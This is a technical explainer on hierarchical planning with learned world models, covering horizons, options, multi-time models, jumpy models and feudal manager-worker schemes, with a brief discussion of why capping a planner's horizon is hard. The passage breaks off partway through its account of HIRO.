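# Hierarchical planning at several timescales with learned world models, and whether its horizon can be capped

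## What is a planning horizon, and what exactly can be bounded?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting what they would lead to. A hierarchical planner divides this work between levels. Higher levels choose among long, coarse steps ("go to the kitchen"), and lower levels find the short steps that carry them out ("turn the left wheel a little"). In recent systems, most of them built for robot arms and simulated mazes, each level predicts the results of its steps with a world model, a neural network that has learned from recorded experience how actions change the environment.

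How far ahead such a system plans, usually called its "horizon", affects what it can do, and some people who work on AI safety would like to limit it. But the word covers at least four different quantities, and limiting one can leave the others unchanged.

### A robot and a cup

Suppose a robot in a living room must fetch a cup from the kitchen. The standard terms for describing its problem come from reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2024) surveys in *Reinforcement Learning*. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot stands, where the cup is, and whether the door is open. The robot sends a command to its motors five times a second. Each command is a *primitive action*, the shortest action the system has. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to what happens,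 here 1 when the cup reaches the living room and 0 at all other times.

The errand takes about two minutes, or 600 primitive actions. Designers usually make distant rewards count for less than near ones by using a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward r that arrives t steps from now contributes γ^t · r. With γ = 0.99, a cup that arrives after 600 steps is worth about 0.002 at the start. With γ = 0.999, it is worth 0.55. The *value function* gives the total discounted reward that the robot can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. Standing in front of the cup has a higher value than standing by the sofa, although neither gives a reward yet.

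The robot has no direct access to the state, only to camera images, so it relies on a world model. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a pair of networks. An encoder turns an image into a vector of numbers, the *latent state*. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a chain of predictions called a *rollout*. Models of this family learn without reward. Instead, the user supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup on the living-room table, and the encoder turns that into a latent state too.

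### Receding-horizon planning

With a world model in hand, the robot can try out actions in prediction before it moves. The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Encode the current camera image as z₁ and the goal picture as z_g.
2. Draw a few hundred random action sequences, each H steps long, and roll the world model out on every one.
3. Score each sequence by how far its last predicted latent state lies from z_g.
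4. Keep the best few, draw new sequences in their neighbourhood, and score again, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Execute the first few actions of the result, take a new image, and start over.

In symbols, the planner searches for the sequence a₁…a_H that minimises ‖F(a₁…a_H; z₁) − z_g‖, where F is the last latent state of the rollout. The repeated narrowing in step 4 is the cross-entropy method, a common search technique. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, Terver and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round, keep the best 10 and run 15 rounds, so each plan takes 4,500 rollouts. A plan has six steps of five primitive actions each, or 30 primitive actions in total. The arm executes the first 15 and then plans again, so an episode of 100 primitive actions takes about seven plans.

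Control engineers call this receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. The end of the plan moves forward as the robot does. Replanning also lets a robot that has drifted off its predicted path detect the error from the next image and correct it.

When the objective is a reward instead of a goal picture, the planner adds up the predicted rewards along each rollout. That raises a difficulty for the cup robot. A plan of six seconds, made by the sofa, contains no reward at all, so every candidate scores zero. The remedy is a *terminal value*, a score for the last state of the plan that stands for everything after it. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, a widely used planner of this type, maximise

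r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H Q,

where Q is a learned estimate of all the discounted reward still to come after step H. Look-ahead and terminal value can stand in for each other. As *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the better the estimate Q, the shorter the simulation the planner needs, and with a perfect Q it would need none to speak of. The distance to the goal picture does the same job in planners without rewards, rather more crudely.

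### Why a flat planner fails on long tasks

A *flat planner* has a single level and searches over primitive actions. There are two standard reasons not to set H to 600 and have it plan the whole errand, and both concern what happens as rollouts get longer.

One is that prediction errors compound. Every prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction, errors included. Terver and colleagues work out how bad this can get. Let δ be the largest error the predictor makes in one step from a true latent state, and let Λ be the most by which it can stretch the difference between two input states. After each step the error is at most Λ times the old error plus δ. Starting from a correct state, the error after H steps is then at most

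δ (Λ^H − 1) / (Λ − 1).

With δ = 0.01 and Λ = 1.1, the error bound is 0.08 after six steps and about 30 after sixty, so a tenfold increase in depth makes the bound nearly 400 times larger. The bound grows only linearly at Λ = 1 and levels off when Λ is below 1, but ordinary networks of this type tend to have Λ above 1.

This is a worst case, and real predictors can do much better. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, rolled a small world model forward 75 time steps in a simple two-room environment, and its error was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The error on a chosen plan can be larger than the average, though, because a planner searches for the sequence with the best predicted outcome, and some sequences look good only because the model is wrong about them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among the known hazards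 of planning with imperfect models. Terver and colleagues saw something similar on a bin-picking task, where the model predicted that the arm would grip the object, but in the simulator the arm moved to the target without it.

The other problem is the size of the search. With b possible actions at every step, there are b^H sequences of length H. If the robot has five possible commands, there are 5^30, or about 9 × 10^20, candidate plans of 30 steps, which is six seconds of movement. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 30,000 years. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a bound on the experience an algorithm needs that also grows exponentially, as A^W, where A is the number of actions and W is the number of steps the planner has to consider.

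Real planners sample action sequences instead of enumerating them, but the search still gets harder as plans get longer. The simulated arm takes four numbers per primitive action, so a plan of 30 actions has 120 dimensions, and a plan of 600 would have 2,400. Better prediction does not reduce the number of dimensions. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a model whose error grows substantially more slowly, but still lists the search over ever more dimensions as a limitation.

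As expected, flat planners succeed less often when the goal is farther away. In one test in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a flat planner had to push a T-shaped block into a given position. It succeeded in 84% of trials when the goal was 25 time steps away, 55% at 50 and 17% at 75.

So engineers keep rollouts short and rely on replanning. *HaM-World* (2026), which tests several such systems, plans six steps ahead with its own planner and five with TD-MPC2, replanning at every step. It also finds that looking further ahead does not reliably raise the score. But the goal may lie far beyond the end of a short rollout. The cup robot's camera, for example, already sees the living room, as in the goal picture, with just the cup missing. Every step towards the kitchen makes the view less like the goal picture, so a planner that looks six seconds ahead and scores views by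 their resemblance to that picture will keep the robot where it is.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, separated this weakness from prediction error by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and keeping the rollout at five steps. Success on sixteen Meta-World tasks was 92% when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away, a drop that no improvement in the world model can prevent. For distant goals, the learned model with replanning succeeded in 30% of episodes. Rolling out all the way to the goal raised the figure to 47%, and providing nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. Producing such subgoals without the expert is essentially the job of a higher level.

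### Four quantities under one word

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines the planning horizon as how far the agent "looks into the future" when deciding what to do. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses "horizon" for something different, the number of stages over which the agent's performance is evaluated. *POMRL* (2022) calculates an "effective planning horizon" of 1/(1 − γ) steps from the discount factor γ. It uses one discount factor to make plans and another to judge the results. The table lists the quantities separately, with plausible settings for the cup robot.

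| Quantity | Meaning | Cup robot | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search depth | Number of its own steps that a planner looks ahead in one plan | 6 | A number in the planner's code |
| Reach | Span of time that one plan covers | 30 primitive actions, or 6 seconds | Search depth and the length of a step |
| Evaluation horizon | How far into the future outcomes count in the objective | About 1,000 primitive actions, or 200 seconds, at γ = 0.999 | The discount factor or a deadline |
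| Pursuit time | How long the system keeps acting towards the same goal, over as many plans as it makes | Two minutes, or all day if someone has locked the kitchen | Whoever changes the goal or stops the robot |

A planner's reach depends on the length of each step as well as on search depth. If each step bundles 50 primitive actions instead of five, a search depth of six covers a minute instead of six seconds.

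A terminal value can make a planner's evaluation horizon longer than its reach. In its official configuration, TD-MPC2 searches only three steps ahead, but it approximates an infinite discounted sum of rewards because Q estimates the rewards after step three. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes such planners as in effect reasoning over an infinite horizon.

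In Singh's experiment, the planner looks five steps ahead, which covers 25 time steps, while the goals lie 100 time steps away. It reached 13 of 50 goals when it scored plans by plain distance between latent states. For faraway goals, that distance stops rising with true distance and eventually falls, so the planner's score could improve while it moved away from the goal. Singh then replaced this measure with a small network trained to estimate how many time steps separate two images. With the same world model and search depth, the planner reached 49 of 50 goals. The result comes from a single toy environment and one training run, and on another set of weights for the same kind of model, the learned score raised success only from 14% to 34%. Still, one case is enough to show that a limit on search depth need not limit how distant a goal the system can reach.

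Designers may not always want a long evaluation horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues proved in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent has to estimate its model from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can yield a better policy. They shorten only the horizon used for planning and still judge the policy over the longer one.

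Pursuit time is independent of all this because it depends on the loop around the planner. If the terminal value is removed and nothing counts beyond the six seconds of the current plan, the robot will still make a new plan towards the same goal picture every few seconds for as long as the picture stays in place, though it may not make progress. It is just as easy to build the reverse case, where an operator withdraws the goal after 30 seconds but each plan made in that time gives weight to outcomes minutes away.

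Nothing after a deadline counts, whereas a discount factor only reduces the weight of later rewards and also sets no point beyond which they stop counting. At γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and a large enough reward further away can still determine what the robot does now.

People concerned with AI safety want to limit horizons mainly because a system that gives weight only to near outcomes should have less to gain from slow schemes, such as gathering resources now for use much later. One can list the settings to limit in a flat planner, but each added level brings more of them. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a hierarchical planner with up to three levels. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal of the level below. This repeats down to the lowest level, which outputs raw actions. Each level has its own search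 depth and reach. A bottom level that looks one second ahead may be working towards a subgoal from a plan that covers a whole two-minute errand. A rule of "at most six steps ahead" could hold at every level and still let the top level plan the whole errand, because its steps can be longer.

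## How do options let a planner jump many steps at once?

The cup robot's errand has three parts: driving to the kitchen, picking up the cup, and carrying it back. Suppose the robot has ten such activities to choose from and plans three activities ahead. The planner then has 1,000 sequences to compare, and the right one covers all 600 primitive actions.

For this to work, the robot must be able to carry out each activity, and the planner must be able to predict in a single step where an activity will end and how much reward it will bring along the way. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formalized both requirements in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They called such an activity an *option*, and later work still builds on their definition.

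### What an option consists of

An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set* I, the states in which the option may start;
- a *policy* π, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs;
- a *termination condition* β, which gives, for every state, the probability that the option stops there.

For "drive to the kitchen", I could be every spot in the living room, π a trained driving controller, and β a rule that equals 0 in the living room and 1 in the kitchen. After each motor command, β determines whether the option stops. If the option continues, π picks the next command from the new state. This makes an option more flexible than a fixed list of commands, because the controller steers the robot back if someone pushes it aside.

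The initiation set and the termination condition also limit the states the policy has to cover. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a routine for docking with a battery charger can start only where the charger is in sight, and it stops as soon as the charger is out of view, so its designer doesn't have to specify what it should do elsewhere. A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after a single step, so a planner can choose between single actions and longer routines.

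The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP the agent picks an action at every time step, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and that action. A *semi-Markov decision process*, or SMDP, is an MDP whose actions may last for different and even random lengths of time. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that an MDP with any fixed set of options is an SMDP, provided the agent chooses only among those options and runs each one to its end. This is because once an option has started in a state s, everything that happens until it stops depends only on s, the option's own rules and the environment. The reward, final state and duration therefore have well-defined probabilities, which is all an SMDP requires.

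Because of the theorem, existing methods for planning and learning in SMDPs apply directly to options, as do the proofs that these methods converge on the right answer. The level that chooses options can treat each one as a single long action and ignore its inner workings.

### Why some options cannot time out

In a *Markov* option, π and β depend only on the current state, so the option can't have a timeout. Suppose the kitchen door is locked and the robot has stopped in front of it. The state is the same after five seconds as after five hours, so the probability that the option ends is the same too, and if that probability is 0, the robot will stand there forever. A designer could set β to 0.01 everywhere, which would end the option after 100 steps on average. But about one run in 150 would still last longer than 500 steps, and there would be no upper limit on a run's length.

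The policy and termination condition of a *semi-Markov* option can depend on everything that has happened since the option started, rather than only on the current state, but not on anything earlier. The option can therefore count its steps and follow a rule such as "stop after 500 steps". Adding a clock to the state would have the same effect. Options that choose among other options are usually semi-Markov too, because their next action depends on which of the smaller options is running.

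### A model that skips the middle

Suppose the robot starts an option o in state s, the option stops after k steps in state s′, and the robot then carries on as usual. The total discounted reward it can expect is

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s′) ],

where V is the value function and E stands for the average over everything random, including k and s′. The rewards that arrive while the option runs make up the reward part of the model:

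r(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k ].

The last term takes a little more work, because the final state and the duration are both uncertain. Write Pr(s′, k) for the probability that the option ends in s′ after exactly k steps. The average of γ^k V(s′) is the sum of Pr(s′, k) · γ^k · V(s′) over every k and every s′. Since V(s′) does not depend on k, one can add up the other two factors over k beforehand and store the result. This is the state-prediction part of the model:

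p(s′ | s, o) = Σ_k Pr(s′, k) γ^k.

The expected total is now r(s, o) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′), which has the same form as the formula for a single primitive action. Sutton and colleagues call r and p together a *multi-time model* because they cover outcomes at many possible times.

The numbers p(s′ | s, o) are probabilities discounted by how long the option takes, so they add up to less than 1. If the cup robot always reaches the kitchen after 250 steps, then with γ = 0.999 the entry for the kitchen is 0.999^250, or 0.78. If one trip in five takes 400 steps because a chair is in the way, the entry falls to 0.76. The robot is certain to arrive in both cases, so the shortfall from 1 is due only to the delay.

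The discount therefore applies per base time step, not per decision. The whole errand takes three decisions, so a discount of 0.999 per decision would leave a reward at the end with 99.7% of its weight. Under the multi-time model, the reward keeps 55%, the same as for a flat planner that chose all 600 motor commands one by one. Longer steps let a planner look further ahead with the same number of decisions, but under this convention they don't change its evaluation horizon, which matters when trying to bound the horizon of a hierarchy.

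A robot can learn such a model by running the option many times from each state and averaging the results. For Markov options, a faster method updates the model after every step. It can also use steps from other activities, as long as the option would have chosen the same action there. In the 1999 experiments, this method learned accurate models significantly faster than waiting for each option to finish. It does not work for options with a timeout, because a timeout makes an option semi-Markov, and the robot has to run semi-Markov options to the end to learn their models.

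### The four-rooms experiment

The standard demonstration uses a small grid world of four rooms joined by four hallway cells. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, which works two times in three. Otherwise it goes in one of the other three directions. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.9. Sutton and colleagues gave the planner eight options, one for each of the two exits in each room. Each option follows the shortest path to its hallway from anywhere in the room and stops when the agent leaves the room. They also gave the planner an accurate model of each option.

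It planned by *value iteration*, which keeps an estimate of the value of every state and improves all the estimates in repeated sweeps. In each sweep, every state gets the best value that any available option offers:

V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ].

The goal was in one of the hallways and started at its true value of 1. All other estimates started at 0. With primitive actions, each sweep updates a cell's value only from its neighbours, so the region of accurate values grew by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most of the grid was still at 0. With the hallway options, the first sweep gave accurate values to every cell in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second did the same for the rest of the grid. The values still changed slightly after that, but the planner already had a complete and optimal policy. Each sweep also took less computation, because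 the planner compared two options per cell instead of four actions, and each option had two possible outcomes instead of four.

The first test favored the hallway options because its goal was in a hallway. The second test put the goal in the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could never reach it, so the planner used them together with the primitive actions. For the first two sweeps, accurate values again spread by one cell at a time. Once they reached a hallway, the hallway options spread them many cells per sweep, and by the fourth sweep the estimates were close to correct everywhere. With primitive actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had values by then.

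Some intermediate plans took odd detours. In the third sweep, for example, a cell in the corner of the goal's room got its value from a plan to walk out to the hallway and back in to the goal. The next sweep replaced this plan with a direct route, which was possible only because the planner could also choose primitive actions.

### What a plan made of options guarantees

A planner that can choose only among options may miss the best possible behaviour, but if the option models are correct, the resulting policy achieves exactly the value that the planner computed. Sutton and colleagues call this the *value achievement property*. They contrast it with planning methods that simplify the state, for example by treating a whole room as one place. Such methods generally give no such guarantee even when their models are correct, because the simplified state may leave out something that affects what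 happens next.

The best plan made of options can be much worse than the best plan overall. In another example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crosses an open plane by going from landmark to landmark, with one option for each of seven landmarks. The best plan using these options takes 600 steps, whereas the best route in primitive actions takes 425, mostly because the options make the agent touch every landmark on its way. The planner can improve on this by comparing, at every step, the value of continuing the current option with the value of switching to another, and switching whenever that value is higher. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never makes the policy worse. In the example, the agent can switch before it reaches a landmark, which shortens the route to 474 steps with hardly any extra computation.

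Interruption lets an agent switch options before the current one ends, much as replanning lets a flat planner change its plan partway through. An agent can therefore plan with long options without ever running one to its end. In the extreme case, it chooses again at every step and uses the long options only to calculate the values that guide its choice.

### When options slow planning down

Adding options does not always help. In *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, first presented in 1998, Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013) study macro-actions, which are options that run until the agent leaves a given region. They point out that if the initial value estimates are too high everywhere, value iteration needs at least as many sweeps with the extra options as without them.

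Each sweep sets a state's value to the highest value among its available actions and options, so adding options can raise that value but never lower it. This helps when estimates start too low, as they did in the four rooms. If they start too high, they have to come down, and each added option can keep them from falling. Designers often use high starting values to make a learning agent try unfamiliar actions.

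Options also change how long each sweep takes. In a maze with 121 cells and 11 rooms, a sweep took Hauskrecht and colleagues 0.045 seconds with primitive actions and 0.12 seconds with the options added. They cut this to 0.019 seconds by dropping the primitive actions and planning only over the cells where one room borders another. The resulting policy was nearly optimal in that maze, but nothing guarantees this in general.

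Building the options also takes work. For the same maze, preparation took about 24 seconds and then saved roughly one second on each new goal, so it saved time overall only after 24 goals, and the routes were about 8% worse on average. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* concluded that the early work as a whole had saved little computation except where people had supplied good options and a good division of the problem by hand.

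### Building options out of options

The four-rooms planner has two levels, with hand-made options on top of primitive actions. In *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, Silver and Ciosek (2012) showed how to add more levels by building the model of a long option from the models of shorter ones.

Put the reward part of an option's model into a column R with one entry per starting state, and the state-prediction part into a table P with one row per starting state and one column per final state. Running option 1 and then option 2 has the combined model

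R = R₁ + P₁R₂ and P = P₁P₂.

Discounting needs no separate step, because P₁ already contains the factor γ^k for the time that option 1 takes. If the cup robot's three activities last 250, 100 and 250 steps, their entries in P are 0.78, 0.90 and 0.78, and the product is 0.55, the same as 0.999^600. The result is itself an option model, so a planner can combine it with other models to cover even more steps. It can also combine a model with itself, and doing this ten times, using the latest result each time, turns a one-step model into a model of 1,024 steps.

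Silver and Ciosek's planner starts with the primitive actions and a list of subgoals, and builds an option for every subgoal at the same time. In each iteration, for each state and subgoal, it looks for the best next move among the primitive actions and all the option models, including unfinished ones. It also determines whether the option should stop or continue after that move. There are no fixed levels, and any option may become part of any other.

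They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twelve discs take at least 4,095 moves. The subgoals were to get each disc onto each peg. They compared it with a flat planner and with a two-level planner that built its options first and then used them unchanged.

| Tower of Hanoi | Flat | Two-level | Compositional |
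|---|---|---|---|
| 12 discs, iterations | 4,096 | 1,142 | 13 |
| 12 discs, updates per state | 4,096 | 6,926 | 272 |
| 8 discs with random errors, iterations | 763 | 335 | 54 |
| 8 discs with random errors, updates per state | 10,059 | 19,200 | 6,858 |

Without errors, each extra disc doubled the flat planner's work and added one iteration to the compositional planner's. When 40% of moves went wrong at random, the compositional planner needed about eight more iterations for each extra disc. The saving in that case is less clear than the iteration counts suggest, because each update to an option model changes a whole row of the table, while each update in the flat planner changes one number. The compositional planner may therefore have done more arithmetic in total. The two-level planner needed more updates than the flat one in both cases shown.

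Even so, one step of the finished model can represent thousands of primitive actions, and the planner reached that step length by itself. But people still supplied the subgoals and a perfect model of the puzzle.

### Where the options come from

Much early work on finding options automatically looked for bottlenecks, such as doorways, and trained an option to reach each one by the shortest path. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows that such options can slow planning. Its first example has two rooms joined by a hallway, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the far room and a reward of −1 for every step on a patch of floor in the near room. The shortest path to the hallway crosses the patch, so an option that takes this path is rarely part of a good plan. Planning with the option's model as well as the primitive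 actions was slower than planning with the primitive actions alone.

Their alternative is the *reward-respecting subtask*. The option collects the same rewards and penalties as the main task while it runs, and gets a bonus if it stops in a state with some chosen feature, such as being in the hallway. To set the size of the bonus, suppose the agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. For feature i, the subtask replaces the current weight w_i with one of the highest values that this weight takes over time, w̄_i. The bonus for stopping in a state is then

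(w̄_i − w_i) · x_i.

This prepares the agent for times when the feature is worth more than it is now. An option for reaching the hallway is useful if the hallway sometimes leads to something valuable, even if it does not today. If w_i never changes, the agent can learn the feature's worth once and doesn't need the option.

With a bonus weight of 1, the option in the two-room example learned to go around the costly patch, and planning with its model was much faster than with primitive actions alone. With a weight of 100, the bonus outweighed the penalties and produced the shortest-path option again. Sutton and colleagues also compared four kinds of option in a larger test with four rooms and random movement errors, and planning was fastest with reward-respecting options. Planning with primitive actions alone started slowly but ended slightly ahead of all four on the measure used, though the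 difference may not be significant. The grids were small, and the researchers chose by hand which features to turn into subtasks.

Sutton's later programme, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), would leave that choice to the agent as well. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a talk summary published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes a cycle of five steps. The agent constructs a new feature of its situation, sets itself the subtask of achieving that feature, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of the option, and plans with the model. All parts of the agent keep learning for as long as it runs, so the cycle never ends. New features can build on earlier ones, so later options can be more abstract.

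In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton compared this to a baby who discovers that a toy makes a sound and then tries to make the sound again. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he also said there were no large-scale examples of OaK yet. The main obstacle is that neural networks that learn continually tend either to forget what they learned earlier or to lose the ability to learn anything new. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and a colleague, Khurram Javed, have left the research firm Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. OaK is still a research plan, and the evidence for it comes from its individual parts.

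### Jumpy world models

Most of the results so far come from grids and puzzles small enough that every state fits in a table. A robot with joints and continuous positions needs a neural network. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network to predict where the robot will be after following a given policy for many steps, without predicting the steps in between.

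One method starts with existing policies, each trained to reach whatever target state it is given, and trains a *geometric horizon model* on top of them. This model takes the current state and action, a policy and a discount factor γ, and samples a future state. The sample is the state reached by following the policy and stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this state is 100 steps ahead on average, but it may be the next state or one several hundred steps away.

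The random halting time makes a policy's value easier to estimate. The process halts after exactly k steps with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so the chance of sampling a future state falls with time at the same rate as its discounted weight. The policy's total discounted reward is therefore the average reward in the sampled states, divided by 1 − γ. The jumpy model needs a handful of samples to estimate this total, whereas a flat planner would need a long rollout.

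The model trains on single recorded steps. With probability 1 − γ, the process halts at the next state, which is in the data. Otherwise, the training target is the model's own prediction from that next state. The model can therefore learn long jumps from its own shorter ones, but errors can build up. Farebrother and colleagues added a term to the training objective that makes predictions for different discount factors consistent, which reduced the prediction error by up to 28% in the largest maze they used. Planning success rose by only about 5% in relative terms, because each jump in their plans covered 50 to 100 steps and the correction matters most beyond 200 steps.

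A plan is a sequence of policies. The robot follows the first policy, switching to the second with probability α₁ after each step. It moves through the later policies in the same way and follows the last one indefinitely. The switching probability serves as an option's termination condition, but it is the same in every state, so a policy stops at a random time and cannot be set to stop when the door is open, as an option can.

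To evaluate a plan, one has to combine the switching with the imagined halting. While policy number k is in charge, the process continues with it for another step only if it neither halts nor switches. The probability of that is

β_k = γ(1 − α_k),

which acts as the discount factor for this stretch of the plan. (This β is unrelated to the termination condition of an option.) The share of the plan's total value that comes from policy k's stretch depends on how likely the process is to halt there. Farebrother and colleagues express this as a weight:

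w_k = (1 − γ)/(1 − β_k) × the product of (γ − β_i)/(1 − β_i) over all earlier policies i.

A two-policy plan with γ = 0.99 and α₁ = 0.1 shows where the formula comes from. After each step under the first policy, the process halts with probability 0.01, switches with probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and otherwise continues, with probability β₁ = 0.891. So the stretch under the first policy ends with probability 0.109 at each step. It ends in a halt with probability 0.01/0.109, or about 0.09, which is w₁, and in a switch with probability 0.099/0.109, or about 0.91. After a switch, the process must halt under the second policy because there is no third, so the probability of ending in a switch is w₂. The weights sum to 1 because the process must halt under one of the two policies.

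On average, the first stretch lasts 1/0.109, or about 9.2 steps, and the second lasts 100 steps if the process reaches it. The average total is 9.2 + 0.908 × 100 = 100 steps, the same as for a single policy with γ = 0.99. Here too, dividing a plan into longer pieces leaves the discounting of base time steps unchanged.

The planner can now score a plan with one sample per policy. It draws a state S₁ from the model for the first policy with discount β₁, then draws S₂ from the model for the second policy, starting at S₁. The estimated value is (w₁ · r(S₁) + w₂ · r(S₂))/(1 − γ). If S₂ is at the goal, where the reward is 1, and S₁ is not, the estimate is about 91. If the model is accurate, the estimate is correct on average.

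The planner samples several hundred sequences of subgoals from the model, scores them all, starts executing the best one, and replans later. If every α is 1, each policy lasts one step and the method reduces to ordinary receding-horizon planning over primitive actions.

Farebrother and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze or a robot arm arranges up to four cubes. On the long tasks, its success rate was about 200% higher than that of planning with primitive actions, or roughly three times as high. The primitive-action planner used a one-step world model with the same architecture and training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the longer jumps fairly well. The method also improved on picking the single best policy and staying with it by 89%, which suggests that combining policies helps, in addition to predicting far ahead.

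Results varied widely around these averages. Policies that simply imitated recorded behaviour completed none of the four-cube tasks alone and 76% of them with the planner. In the largest maze, adding the planner raised the same kind of policy's success rate from 0% to only 3%, and a stronger policy's from 42% to 79%. A planner that combines existing skills depends on those skills to get the robot from one subgoal to the next. The researchers also set the switching probabilities by hand, and the model predicts the simulator's own state variables, not latent states learned from camera images.

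*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (October 2026) returns to activities with a definite end. It trains a policy on demonstrations of complete skills and counts one run of that policy as one step of the world model. The planner keeps the policy fixed and searches over the inputs that determine how it carries out the skill. A search six steps deep therefore covers six complete skills, however long each takes.

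## How do planners that set subgoals divide work between levels?

A planner that uses options can choose only among the ready-made activities it has. Planners can also take long steps by setting subgoals. The cup robot's higher level could output a target state, such as standing in the kitchen doorway, and a single lower level could learn to reach whatever target it receives. Any state the lower level can reach then becomes a possible long step, so nobody has to draw up a list of activities.

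### The feudal scheme

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) modelled such a system on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and controls that level's rewards, while its own rewards come from the level above. Later systems often have two levels, the *manager* and the *worker*. Two rules govern how they interact.

Under *reward hiding*, a worker's reward depends only on whether it reaches its subgoal. Suppose the cup robot's manager sends the worker to the bathroom when the cup is in the kitchen. The worker gets its full reward for reaching the bathroom, and would get nothing for finding the cup in the kitchen instead. This lets the worker learn to get around the house long before the manager has completed a single errand.

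Under *information hiding*, each level receives only the information it needs for its own choices. A manager that chooses between rooms receives the robot's current room but not its position within that room, and the worker receives no information about why its subgoal was chosen. Each level therefore has fewer situations to learn about.

Dayan and Hinton tried the scheme on a 32-by-32 maze. They repeatedly divided it into quarters and assigned a manager to every region. A manager could order a move to the neighbouring region in one of four directions, or a search for the goal inside the current region. Compared with a flat learner, the feudal system took longer to reach the goal at first and then improved much faster. The same happened after they moved the goal, because the lower levels had already learned how to move around the maze. In larger mazes, the feudal system overtook the flat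 one sooner. However, Dayan and Hinton had hardly tuned either learner and advised caution in interpreting the results.

One drawback of the scheme is that workers must learn to carry out every order, including orders that no good plan would contain. Another is that a manager's coarse view can leave out something that affects what happens next. Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make a task impossible to solve.

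### Orders that change their meaning

The slow start in the maze comes partly from a problem that all systems of this kind share. A manager learns what its orders lead to by trying them out, but the result depends on the worker, which is still learning. Early in training, "go to the kitchen doorway" may end with the robot stuck behind the sofa. A few thousand attempts later, the same order takes it to the doorway. The manager's old experience no longer predicts what the order will do, even though the house hasn't changed. This makes the manager's environment *non-stationary*.

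Dayan and Hinton discarded the misleading experience, so a manager learned from a move only if all the levels below had carried out their commands. This is safe, but an untrained worker rarely carries out its commands, so the manager learns little early on.

Three later systems replaced the maze experiment's tables with neural networks and used more efficient remedies: HIRO, from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018); Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), from *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017); and Director, from *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

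| | HIRO | HAC | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| What the higher level sees | Positions and speeds of the robot's body and joints, and the target location | The current state, and the goal from above | A latent state computed from camera images and joint sensors |
| When it sets a new subgoal | Every 10 primitive actions | When the level below reaches the subgoal or has taken H actions | Every 8 primitive actions |
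| Higher level's reward | The task reward | −1 per subgoal until it reaches its own goal | The task reward, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states |
| Lower level's reward | Closeness to the subgoal | −1 per action until it reaches the subgoal | Similarity between its latent state and the subgoal |

In HIRO, HAC and Director, a trained policy at each level outputs the next action or subgoal directly. These systems don't compare candidate plans before acting, as the receding-horizon planners do, or search for subgoals in latent space, as the hierarchical joint-embedding planners do. HIRO and HAC have no world model, and Director uses its world model to train the policies. All three account for the future through learned value estimates.

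### HIRO: rewriting old orders

HIRO's manager expresses each subgoal as a change in position, for example "four metres forward and one to the left", with matching targets for the joints. As the robot moves, a fixed formula subtracts the distance already covered, so the target stays in the same place. After every primitive action, the worker's reward is minus the remaining distance.

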